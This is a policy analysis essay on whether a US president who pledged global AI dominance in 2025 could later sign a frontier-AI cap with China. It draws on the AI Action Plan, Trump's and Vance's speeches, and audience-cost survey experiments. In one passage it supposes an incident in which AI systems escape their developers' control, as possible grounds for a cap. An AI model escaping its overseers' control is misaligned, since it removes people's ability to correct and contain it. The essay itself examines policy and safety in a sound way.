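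Some supporters took the speech as rejecting restraint as well as regulation. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, recalled that interest groups at earlier summits had tried to slow or even pause AI development. It concluded that the US government now wanted no part of those efforts.

Other passages would be awkward for a president who signed a cap with China. According to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), an edited version of the text, Vance warned foreign governments that technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes never benefit them in the long run. He also advised suspicion whenever a dominant company asks for safety regulation, because the rules might serve the company more than the public. Opponents could cite both warnings against an agreement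 with Beijing that the leading American AI companies supported.

Vance left room for later limits on AI. He objected to restricting it "now", when it was just taking off, and he asked for international rules that would encourage the technology, not for an absence of rules. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his assurance that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

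The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. More than 60 governments signed it, including China's, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain immediately gave a reason.

The refusal to sign is weak evidence of opposition to a cap on frontier AI, because the declaration did not propose one. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published opens with the public interest, digital divides and the United Nations' development goals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also urged countries not to sign. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, it found the declaration vague and unambitious.

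### The text of the Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, a day after the deadline in Order 14179. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser and secretary of state.

The AI Action Plan opens with an epigraph from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The two adjectives make explicit that the United States should have no challengers, which the January order only implied. The word "maintain" implies that the task never ends.

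The AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (roughly, the network of companies, customers, chips and software) will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race and calls itself "our roadmap to victory". The introduction mentions competitors without naming any. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies the opponent as China, and at the launch Trump spoke of beating China.

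The Plan has three pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies should remove regulation, speed up the adoption of AI and fund research. This pillar contains the demand that bears most directly on frontier AI: "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world".
- **Infrastructure.** The government should issue faster permits for data centres and chip factories, expand the electricity supply and train workers.
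- **International diplomacy and security.** The country should sell American AI to allies, deny advanced chips to adversaries and test frontier models for national security risks.

Very little of the plan binds the companies that build frontier AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government. The White House describes its contents as near-term recommendations, so a president who signed an agreement to cap frontier AI several years later would probably not violate any instruction in it, though the cap could still contradict the promise to win.

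### Trump's speech at the launch

Trump presented the Plan late that afternoon in a Washington auditorium. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD among the people he mentioned. *AI Action Plan Channels Rally Energy, Ignites US Policy Debate* (Carvão, 2025) describes the speech as a mix of campaign-style showmanship and concrete proposals.

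Trump said that America had started the AI race and that "America is going to win it", a line the White House put on its website. He also declared it US policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI, according to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*. Taken literally, that policy rules out giving up any of the lead for safety.

Trump also answered the main argument for restraint. He granted that AI could bring peril as well as progress, but said that its power was no reason for "retreat from this new frontier". He argued that the danger made it more important for America to develop AI first and best. A president who defended a cap by pointing to the danger would be using an argument Trump had already publicly rejected. This passage conflicts with a cap more directly than any other in the 2025 statements.

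He also had a low threshold for what counted as losing. In a passage about overregulation, he accused Biden of having had "a plan to lose the AI race", though Biden's main demand on frontier developers had been that they report very large training runs. If requiring reports counted as losing, an agreement to stop those runs surely would too.

Other parts of the speech were milder. Trump said that the United States was getting along very well with China and that he respected President Xi Jinping. He wanted rules, as long as they were smart. His warning against forfeiting the race was about exports, because he feared that American restrictions would push friendly countries towards rival technology. He named "getting rid of woke" as the third pillar of the strategy, whereas the Plan's third pillar is diplomacy and security.

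Trump would find this promise harder to disown than the Plan's text, because he made it himself, in front of executives who had a strong interest in it. The White House then collected the industry's praise in a release preserved by The American Presidency Project. In it, Steve Kinard, president of the AI Innovation Association, said the Plan positioned the United States "to win the AI race". Such endorsements are evidence that an organised audience heard the promise and liked it. It is less clear whether that audience would punish a broken promise, because technology companies had reason to welcome faster permits and lighter regulation however the Plan was presented.

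### Passages that leave room for restraint

The Plan also contains programmes that a government considering a cap would want. The White House accepts that the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks if they are used for cyberattacks or to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test these models with their developers.

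The stated reasoning is that American models are ahead, so any dangerous abilities they have are ones adversaries will soon have too. This supports staying ahead, since the leader gets the earliest warning. But it can also support a cap, because if dangerous abilities reach China soon after American companies develop them, American progress brings the threat closer.

The White House concedes that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The Plan therefore proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems and their resistance to attack. The programme is meant to let the armed forces use AI more fully, but a president could cite the same concession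 as a reason to wait for the research to catch up.

The biosecurity proposals are the strictest because they would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wants to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises, and to work with allies on international adoption. The rule would restrict access to biological material but would not limit the AI models that might help someone misuse it.

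Under the plan, the government would revise its cybersecurity incident response playbooks and equip teams to limit the damage when AI systems fail. Intelligence agencies would also collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which could later help the United States check whether another country was obeying a cap.

The White House does not specify what should happen if a test finds a model too dangerous to release, and it gives no official the power to stop a training run. These programmes therefore do not themselves restrain AI development. But a president who later agreed to limits could cite the test results as new information to excuse the change, and could add that testing was always part of the plan to win.

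### Export controls and international bodies

Export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad, are one form of regulation that the Plan would tighten. The White House wants to deny adversaries advanced AI chips, although Trump later approved some sales to China. Its proposals include:

- using location features in chips to check that they are not in "countries of concern";
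- working with intelligence agencies to find countries through which buyers divert chips;
- extending controls on chipmaking machines to their component sub-systems;
- pressing allies to adopt the same controls, with tariffs among the possible penalties.

Location checks could also help enforce a cap, because inspectors could hardly apply the limit on unmonitored chips that Scher and colleagues propose without knowing where the chips were. But support for export controls does not imply support for a cap. Controls slow only the rival, so someone who wanted to widen the American lead could favour them and oppose any limit on American companies.

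The Plan is more hostile to international governance. The White House lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It says too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape surveillance standards. The Plan directs American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

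These complaints are about large forums, so most of them would not apply to a cap negotiated directly between Washington and Beijing. The Plan neither proposes nor rules out such talks. But a president would find it hard to describe a limit on frontier AI as promoting innovation, and the cooperation described in the Plan is with "like-minded nations", which in this context hardly includes China.

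### What would count as losing

The space race is an awkward model for the AI race. It had a clear end, the Moon landing of 1969, and President John F. Kennedy had set the deadline eight years earlier. The Plan has no comparable goal or date. The space race also left room for agreements between the rivals. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union joined a treaty against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and both continued their Moon programmes. However, that treaty did not limit the rockets on which the race depended, whereas a cap on frontier AI would limit what the two countries in the AI race are competing to build.

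Because the Plan does not say what would count as winning the race, the best available test is its own list of aims. A cap on training would affect some of those aims much more than others.

| Aim in the Plan | Prospects under a cap on training |
|---|---|
| The largest AI ecosystem | Good, because sales and use of existing models could keep growing |
| The most powerful AI systems | Depends on whether the terms let China catch up |
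| Allies that build on American technology | Good, unless the agreement also restricts exports |
| Leadership in AI breakthroughs | Poor if the agreement also restricts research |
| Keeping advanced chips from adversaries | Good, unless China demands chips in return for signing |

### Whether a cap abandons the race or wins it

On one view, a cap would abandon the race, because a country that agrees to stop before the finish has not won, even if it was ahead. Trump promised to do whatever it took and said that danger was no reason to retreat. On this reading, he promised to keep going, so no amount of progress before the signing would fulfil the promise. The Plan calls for the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems, but an equal ceiling would let China build systems just as powerful. If the country with the largest ecosystem sets global standards, the United States would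 be risking that influence when it was best placed to secure it. And if China cheated while the United States kept to the cap, China could overtake it.

The argument that a cap could secure the win relies on "dominance" meaning a country's position relative to others. A leader can keep that position if everyone slows down together. The White House says that America already leads in models, computing hardware and data-centre construction, so an agreement could preserve an advantage that might otherwise disappear. American companies could keep selling chips and existing models abroad, which would avoid the forfeit that Trump warned about. The cap would also stop adversaries from acquiring the dangerous abilities that the White House expects them to have soon. Finally, a model that its developers could not control would be a poor tool for achieving American dominance.

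This second argument depends heavily on the agreement's terms. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries accept a ceiling at the current American level. If the Chinese developers keep up their pace, they reach it in six months and the American lead disappears. Under a speed limit, the gap stays the same if both countries improve at the same permitted rate. Amodei's idea of speed limits, extended to China, would therefore be easier to reconcile with the 2025 promise than the fixed ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

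China, however, has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. Beijing is therefore most likely to reject the terms that would best protect a president from the charge of surrender. A compromise might set the same limit for both countries in exchange for inspections or continued American advantages in chips, but the president would then have to persuade people that those advantages amounted to winning.

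A close reading of the Plan gives a president reasonable material to argue that a limit on American companies would preserve the country's lead, because most of the Plan's aims concern relative position, markets and security. The launch speech gives much less. Opponents would have an easier job because they could quote a single line about winning, while the president would have to explain that argument. But Trump never defined victory, so he could declare that the United States had already won.

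### Repetition after the launch

The administration repeated the promise in an export order that Trump signed on the day of the launch. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) states that the country must lead in frontier AI and spread its technology worldwide to secure "continued technological dominance". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, restates the January goal of "global AI dominance".

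Trump renewed the pledge in the November and December orders. The November order, known as the Genesis Mission order, launched a federal effort to use AI in scientific research. He signed the other, on state AI laws, in front of reporters on 11 December (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025).

In the July Plan, the White House said that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" on AI. In his speech the same day, Trump called for a single federal standard that would override all the states. The December order, with its national framework, moved policy towards the speech. If that pattern holds, Trump's own words are better evidence of what he meant by winning than the careful passages his advisers wrote.

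The message continued into 2026. In his February *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) reminded delegates that Vance had tried to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity.

Repeating the promise could raise the audience cost of a cap. When a president makes a promise many times, more people hear it, and fewer can believe that it was a slip or an adviser's invention. Companies may also plan investments around it, which gives them a grievance if the president changes course. And if he renews the pledge after new evidence of danger appears, he cannot easily cite that evidence to justify a cap.

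Repeating a vague promise does not make it clearer, and the December 2025 order committed Trump to much the same goal as the January order. Listeners may also start to treat a familiar phrase as a slogan, particularly when officials apply it to exports, scientific research and state laws alike. Voters who had heard "dominance" used this way might not see a cap on frontier AI as breaking a specific promise, although the repetition could still raise the cap's policy cost.

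## Experiments on leaders who go back on public commitments

Political scientists have measured how much approval a president loses by breaking a public commitment, mostly by asking survey respondents about hypothetical military crises. The experiments described here give a rough estimate of this loss, known as an audience cost, and identify what makes it larger or smaller. None of them tested a dominance pledge followed by a cap on frontier AI, so applying them to AI means reasoning by analogy from threats of war.

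### Approval lost through an empty threat

Most later experiments copy the one in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Tomz surveyed 1,127 American adults online in 2004, in a sample chosen to represent the country. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the background, including the attacker's strength and motives and whether the invasion would harm American safety and the economy, so that the result would not depend on any single detail. Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. The attacker conquered its neighbour in both versions, so any difference in opinion had to come from the threat.

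Among people who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of the president, compared with 33 percent of those who read that the president stayed out. The audience cost was 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 22. Still, slightly more than half of those who read about the empty threat did not disapprove.

Tomz found that backing down lowered a leader's approval across the whole population, and especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. If the same held for AI, national polls would understate the political damage to a president, because activists and donors would disapprove more strongly than the average voter.

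According to Trager and Vavreck, whose own experiments are described below, the domestic cost of backing out was also higher once fighting had begun, but adding a show of force to a verbal threat made no difference. By analogy, each new speech about winning the AI race might add little to the domestic cost of agreeing to a cap. Nothing in AI policy corresponds closely to the start of fighting.

### Dislike of the pledge itself

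Researchers can test Chaudoin's objection that some people dislike the threat itself, not the failure to carry it out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the penalty for the threat a "belligerence cost" and separate it from the penalty for inconsistency. Separating the two requires an experiment that includes a president who makes the threat and carries it out, since that president is belligerent but consistent. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties varies considerably depending on who supports the leader. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency damages the country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence.

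The same separation is possible for AI. The invented figures used earlier for an unpopular cap can be extended with a president who pledges dominance and never signs a cap:

| Invented example: approval (%) | Disliked pledge | Popular pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge, no cap | 50 | 50 |
| Pledge, no cap | 48 | 53 |
| No pledge, cap | 44 | 44 |
| Pledge, then cap | 40 | 40 |
| Audience cost (44 − 40) | 4 | 4 |
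| Effect of the pledge alone (50 − 48, or 50 − 53) | 2 | −3 |
| Inconsistency cost (audience cost minus effect of the pledge alone) | 2 | 7 |

The audience cost is four points in both columns. Where people disliked the pledge, two of those points are disapproval of the pledge itself, which the president would have faced without signing a cap, so the penalty for inconsistency is two points. Where people liked the pledge, the president also loses the three points gained from making it, so the penalty is seven. This calculation assumes that the pledge would have pleased or annoyed people equally whether or not a cap followed.

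A president with mostly hawkish supporters therefore stands to lose more approval by agreeing to a cap than the national average suggests. These supporters are more likely to have welcomed the promise of dominance and to resent its abandonment. Doves who disliked the race from the start may still hold the pledge against the president, but they already disapprove, so their disapproval is not a reason to avoid a cap.

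### Wording and party

Dominance is a vague promise, and presidents lose less support for breaking vague promises than specific ones. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Vavreck presented a similar crisis to 10,400 Americans after the 2006 congressional elections and varied what the president said. In one version the United States would "not tolerate this invasion", and in another its military would protect the smaller country. A president who then did nothing lost less support after the first, vaguer statement. As real examples, Trager and Vavreck contrast George H. W. Bush's declaration that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's announcement that the navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. "Global AI dominance" is much closer to Bush's wording. The AI Action Plan's demand for the most powerful AI systems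 in the world is more specific, but it still does not commit the president to a particular action.

In a second experiment, during the 2008 presidential campaign, Trager and Vavreck measured approval after every possible end to the crisis, including a year-long war in which more than 4,000 American troops died without achieving their objective. They found that backing down can lose a president so much approval that fighting a war the country will not win would be the better political choice. The worry for AI is that a president could likewise keep racing after concluding that the race is dangerous, because stopping would look like surrender.

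The parallel is incomplete, because in the experiment the president who backs down gets nothing and the aggressor conquers its neighbour, whereas under a mutual cap China would stop too. Presidents did best when the foreign government gave way, and a mutual cap partly resembles that outcome. The most important outcome for AI that Trager and Vavreck did not test is a compromise in which both sides give something up. They left the question of how voters judge one to later research.

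A president's party did not change the basic penalty for an empty threat. Republican presidents did have higher approval than Democratic ones after peaceful outcomes, particularly among independents, which fits the idea that hawks find it easier to make peace. Republican support in Congress helped a Democratic president who chose peace, but Democratic support helped a Republican president only in going to war. If this pattern applied to AI, a Republican who signed a cap could not count on Democratic endorsements to win over doubtful voters.

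Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether Trump escapes the penalty for backing down by naming him as the president who did so. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally, even though his supporters have stayed loyal through many changes of position. He could reduce the penalty by explaining that backing down was in America's interest. That is encouraging for a president who wants to defend a cap, because he could give the same justification for almost any agreement. But the article came out six years before Trump promised to win the AI race.

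### New information as a justification

The best evidence on leaders' excuses for changing course comes from Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups of about 370. The scenarios included presidents who threatened force and then did nothing, and presidents who promised to stay out and then sent troops. In some scenarios, the president justified the change by citing new information about whether involvement was in the country's interest, and military experts agreed.

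| What the president said | What the president did | Approve (%) | Compared with a consistent president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51 | – |
| Would use force | Stayed out | 29 | −22 |
| Would use force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65 | +14 |
| Would use force | Used force | 53 | – |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41 | −12 |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51 | −2 (not significant) |

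The explanation mattered more than the broken threat. Backing down without an explanation reduced support by 22 points, but a president who cited new information had 36 points more support than one who did not, and was more popular than a president who had never made a threat. Levendusky and Horowitz had found a weaker version of this result in 2012. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, against 33 percent for one who never got involved, but the difference was not statistically significant. Read cautiously, both experiments suggest that a good explanation can cancel the penalty for backing down, though a net gain is less certain.

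A president who signed a cap could cite new information, such as a test in which a model helped design a weapon, or an incident in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. But the experiments made this excuse unusually easy to accept. Respondents read that the information existed and that the experts agreed, and no opponent disputed either. AI researchers disagree about the risks, and companies that stood to lose from a cap would publicise the disagreement. In a follow-up survey by Levy and colleagues, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on their own, with new intelligence working slightly better. Convincing evidence might therefore reduce the penalty for a president even without expert consensus.

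The information used to justify a reversal would also have to be new. Trump acknowledged in July 2025 that AI could bring peril and said this was no reason to retreat, so a general warning about danger would only repeat what he had already considered and dismissed. A specific discovery after that date would be a much better excuse. A successor could use a wider range of evidence because they would not have made the July argument.

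It is unclear which broken promise in the table a cap most resembles. A president who signed one would be declining to do what they had promised, as in the 22-point case. But Levy and colleagues suggest that empty threats may draw a larger penalty because a threat specifies what will trigger action, so the failure is easy to recognise, whereas people may hear a promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". The dominance pledge has no trigger either. If that explanation is right, the penalty for a cap should be closer to 12 points than to 22, and could be lower than both. The sample also calls for caution because 86 percent of respondents were under 44, about twice the national share, although the results held across subgroups.

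Researchers also disagree about why people punish inconsistency, and the reason affects how far the results apply to AI. Respondents in Levy and colleagues' survey worried mainly about whether other countries would believe future American promises and threats, and less about the president's competence. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post reporting research done with the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, concludes instead that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the country's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs.

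If voters mainly care about credibility abroad, agreeing to a cap should do a president little political harm at home. Trump made the promise of dominance to Americans, not as a threat to China, so breaking it would give foreign governments little reason to doubt American threats. If voters mainly care about competence, the terms of the agreement matter more. A president who obtained inspections and a matching limit on China could look like a skilled negotiator, while one who signed after a rushed summit might seem to have misjudged AI in 2025 or given in later.

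### Offering another policy instead

A president can also replace the promised policy with a milder one. In *Backing up, not backing down*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) points out that existing research examines leaders who make a threat and then do nothing, whereas real leaders often take a milder action, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force. Lin-Greenberg treats the milder action as a way to reduce the audience cost.

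For AI, the equivalent would be a cap accompanied by other measures to keep the United States ahead. A president could tighten export controls, fund defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, or expand the military's use of existing models, and present the package as a safer route to dominance. People who supported the race for the sake of security might accept this, but those who wanted the United States to build the most powerful AI possible would not, because no other policy provides that.

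The substitute also has to remain available after the negotiations. A president who has decided against war can impose sanctions without the opponent's consent. But China would have a say in the terms of a cap and might demand access to American chips in return for signing, which would remove the most obvious compensation for hawks. A president would be safer relying on measures that China could not bargain away, such as spending on domestic cyber defence.

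The two excuses can also conflict. Citing new information implies that the race itself has become too dangerous, while offering a substitute policy implies that the president is still trying to win it by other means. A president who did both would need to explain why the danger justified limiting new models but did not rule out, for example, giving the armed forces more of the existing ones.

### Threats over trade

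Military crises may be a poor model for a contest in which companies compete for customers. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark 2021) tested how Americans react to a president's threat to raise tariffs on a country with which the United States had a trade deficit, either China, Canada or an unnamed country. Respondents read that the president left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or went ahead with the increase. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it.

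People preferred the retreat to the tariffs, so the policy cost of retreating, in the terms used for AI, was negative. They thought less of the president for making the original threat, but that part of the audience cost is unrelated to inconsistency. If people think of AI dominance as they think of tariffs, they might dislike the boast and welcome the agreement.

Tariffs are an imperfect comparison because they raise prices for the people answering the survey, so backing down spares them a direct cost. The benefits of a cap on frontier AI would be much less visible, since they would mostly be harms avoided. The administration has also presented AI dominance as a matter of national security since January 2025. The more voters accept that description, the more their reaction to a cap is likely to resemble the reactions in the military experiments.

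### The historical record

Survey experiments isolate the penalty for inconsistency by drawing attention to the inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the penalty matters as much in real politics, where news coverage may not dwell on the gap between a leader's words and actions as a survey does. They therefore looked for the penalty in several crises since 1945 where it should have been easy to find.

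In the Suez crisis of 1956, the democratic side backed down from one of the clearest ultimatums of the period, and its public did not punish the leader for the empty threat. The public did punish the leader in the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard warn that this is not enough to establish an audience cost, since a hawkish public may simply have wanted tougher action. The decisive evidence would be a public that opposed military action and then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat, and they found no clear case of this. Where audience costs did appear, they were secondary, and the public had been hawkish before the leader said anything.

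In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British public was already furious about the French advance, and hard-liners in the cabinet had been pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm, when he published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. Observers thought this left him unable to back down, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that the pressure led to the commitment rather than resulting from it.

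The same could be true of AI dominance. If Trump promised to win the race because technology companies and China hawks already wanted him to, their anger at a cap would mostly be about the cap itself rather than the broken promise, and they would be angry at any president who signed one. If much of the public never wanted a race, the historical record suggests that it would hardly punish a president for leaving it.

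Tomz's results suggest otherwise. Snyder and Borghard note that he argued audience costs should be larger when the public has good reasons to be dovish. The disagreement may come partly from what each method can detect. In a survey, a dove can penalise the president for having made the threat at all, which is the belligerence cost again. In a real crisis, the same dove may be so relieved to avoid a war that the threat no longer matters. A public worried about AI might resent the years of race rhetoric or be glad that they were over.

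### Costs that leaders avoid

The selection bias that Tomz described also affects these case studies, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down tend not to do it. For this reason, some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*.

Snyder and Borghard accept part of this argument but think it goes too far. A threat creates an audience cost only if the leader risks punishment by making it, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so the consequences must sometimes be visible. They also offer a simpler reason why leaders rarely bluff: empty threats are bad policy.

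Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco modelled disputes as a game that countries play repeatedly, then estimated each country's hidden audience costs from its leaders' behaviour as disputes developed. They found, counterintuitively, that a country with higher audience costs has more reason to start disputes, because the prospect of punishment at home commits it to standing firm and pushes its opponent to back down. A US government might accept the audience costs of a dominance pledge for a similar reason, hoping to convince China that the United States would not stop. That strategy makes a negotiated cap harder to reach if China concludes that American leaders could not win support for one at home.

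Whether leaders sign depends on how they expect voters to react, and their expectations may be wrong. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave the invasion scenario to 47 members of the British parliament and asked how most voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent expected a majority of voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. The sample was small, and the interval around the 44-point difference runs from 19 to 66 points. In the American survey, fewer than half of respondents disapproved of the empty threat. This is weak evidence that politicians overestimate the penalty, since British and American voters may differ. If politicians do overestimate it, a president could reject a cap for fear of a reaction that most of the public would not have.

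### Testing a pledge of AI dominance

A direct test would tell some respondents that a president had promised AI dominance and tell others nothing about a promise. Half of each group would then read that the president signed a cap on frontier AI. Those four groups would provide every figure in the invented table above. Researchers would also need to vary whether China accepted the same limit, because none of the military scenarios includes an agreement that restrains both sides.

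Measuring the effect of race language requires a separate comparison. Suppose two groups of respondents read about a president who has made no pledge and signs a cap, but one group first reads that the United States is racing China. If that group approves less of the cap, the race framing has raised the cap's policy cost. Researchers could easily mistake this effect for an audience cost if their experiment mentioned the race only in the president's promise, because only the respondents who heard the promise would have heard about the race.

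With approval at a little over 40 percent, such an experiment would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the true audience cost is four points. Groups of 370, like those of Levy and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. A small study that found no penalty could therefore have missed a loss large enough to decide a close election.

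## Hawkish presidents who signed arms limits

The experiments on empty threats suggest that tough words hurt a president who later compromises, but other research suggests they can help. Richard Nixon built a career on opposing communism, then visited Beijing in 1972 and returned more popular. Many political scientists have since argued that voters accept concessions more readily from hawks, because they trust them not to give too much away. If that holds for AI, the dominance language of 2025 could make it politically easier for Trump to sign a cap.

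### Why voters might trust a hawk

A president has intelligence reports and expert advice about whether a rival will keep an agreement. Most voters have neither, so they judge the agreement partly by who proposes it. A dove might propose one even if the rival is likely to cheat, because doves want agreements for their own sake. A hawk would presumably propose one only with strong evidence that the rival will comply, so voters find the same treaty more reassuring when a hawk signs it.

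In *The Politics of Risking Peace*, Schultz (2005) modelled two distrustful states with two periods to learn whether they can cooperate. Neither state knows at first what the other wants. According to Goldfien (2025) in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Schultz also saw an electoral motive for the leader of a hawkish party to try diplomacy, since doing so moves the leader towards the political centre and may win over the median voter.

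Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, applied the point about trust to arms treaties in the US Senate. In their model, a politician's satisfaction with the country's military spending is:

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources the country spends on its military, and *r* is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's portion of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by *g*, the weight the politician gives to it, which is high for hawks.

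Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the United States spends 20 percent and the rival 10 percent. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 considers the U.S. level ideal, while a dove with a *g* of 0.4 would prefer to spend 10 percent. If the rival cuts its spending to 5 percent, the hawk's ideal falls to about 16 percent and the dove's to about 9 percent. The hawk wants to cut only if the rival does, while the dove would like to halve spending anyway. Senators can therefore infer from a hawk's signature, but not from a dove's, that the president expects the rival to comply.

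Being hawkish helps a president only up to a point. The rival also insists on some minimum American cut, and a president who is too hawkish will refuse to make it and never reach an agreement.

### What a dove has to pay

A dovish president can still get a treaty through the Senate if someone more trusted vouches for it. Kreps and colleagues call this person an endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The extra concessions a dove makes are called the "ratification premium".

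Senators have reason to trust an endorsement even when the president has offered something in return for it. An endorser who knew that the rival would cheat would demand far more for supporting the treaty, so accepting a modest offer is evidence that the treaty is safe. The president would have to offer more to win the deciding senator's vote directly. That senator does not know whether the rival is trustworthy, and would want an offer so large that no president with an untrustworthy partner would match it.

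In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such motive. As the parties move apart, more presidents face the same problem as a dovish president and must concede more to win an endorsement. This gives them a reason to use executive agreements.

### An experiment on hawks and doves

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used a series of survey experiments to test the hawk's advantage. One experiment used China as the rival, which makes it unusually relevant to a cap on AI. For that experiment, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027. They randomly varied whether Richards was known as a hawk or a dove and, separately, whether he was a Republican or a Democrat. All respondents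 read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half then read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

Conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, the dove significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk ended up more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular. Respondents were more confident that the policy served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and more inclined to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

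The pledge could still hurt Trump on balance, even though this 23-point advantage is larger than the 16-point penalty that Tomz measured for an empty threat. The 23 points are the difference between a hawk and a dove, and a president who had never promised dominance would not necessarily be a dove. The audience cost comes entirely from the pledge, but the pledge helps Trump only to the extent that it made him look more hawkish than he already did. He had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, so the pledge may have added little to his reputation as a hawk.

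Mattes and Weeks also varied the president's reputation rather than whether he had made a promise. Respondents read that the hawkish president had a record of favouring toughness, but not that he had vowed to keep the troops in the Arctic. He also acted alone, whereas a mutual cap would itself commit China to the kind of friendly response that benefited the hawk in the experiment.

Scholars have disagreed about whether Trump has this advantage. Before his 2018 summit with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, Mattes and Weeks thought he would lose less support than a dove if the talks failed, and might gain some if they succeeded. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, doubted this because they thought he might be too hawkish to make the necessary concessions. They also argued that foreign policy successes bring large, lasting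 gains in popularity mainly when the other party's voters rally to the president, and that many Democrats would oppose anything involving Trump. The second objection matters less for a cap on frontier AI, because Trump would only need to avoid a heavy loss of support.

### Nixon and the 1972 agreements

Nixon is the nearest precedent for a president who pledged supremacy and then accepted a limit. In a radio address during the 1968 campaign, he promised to restore clear American military superiority over the Soviet Union. A week after taking office, he told reporters that he preferred the word "sufficiency". In May 1972, he signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement restricted building new long-range missiles for five years, which left the Soviet Union with more missiles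 than the United States, although the American ones were better.

There is little evidence that Nixon suffered an audience cost. The Democratic-controlled Senate approved each agreement by 88 votes to 2, and Nixon won re-election in a landslide that November. But he had dropped his promise of superiority more than three years before the agreements, so they did not look like a sudden reversal. Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly renewed his pledge of AI dominance.

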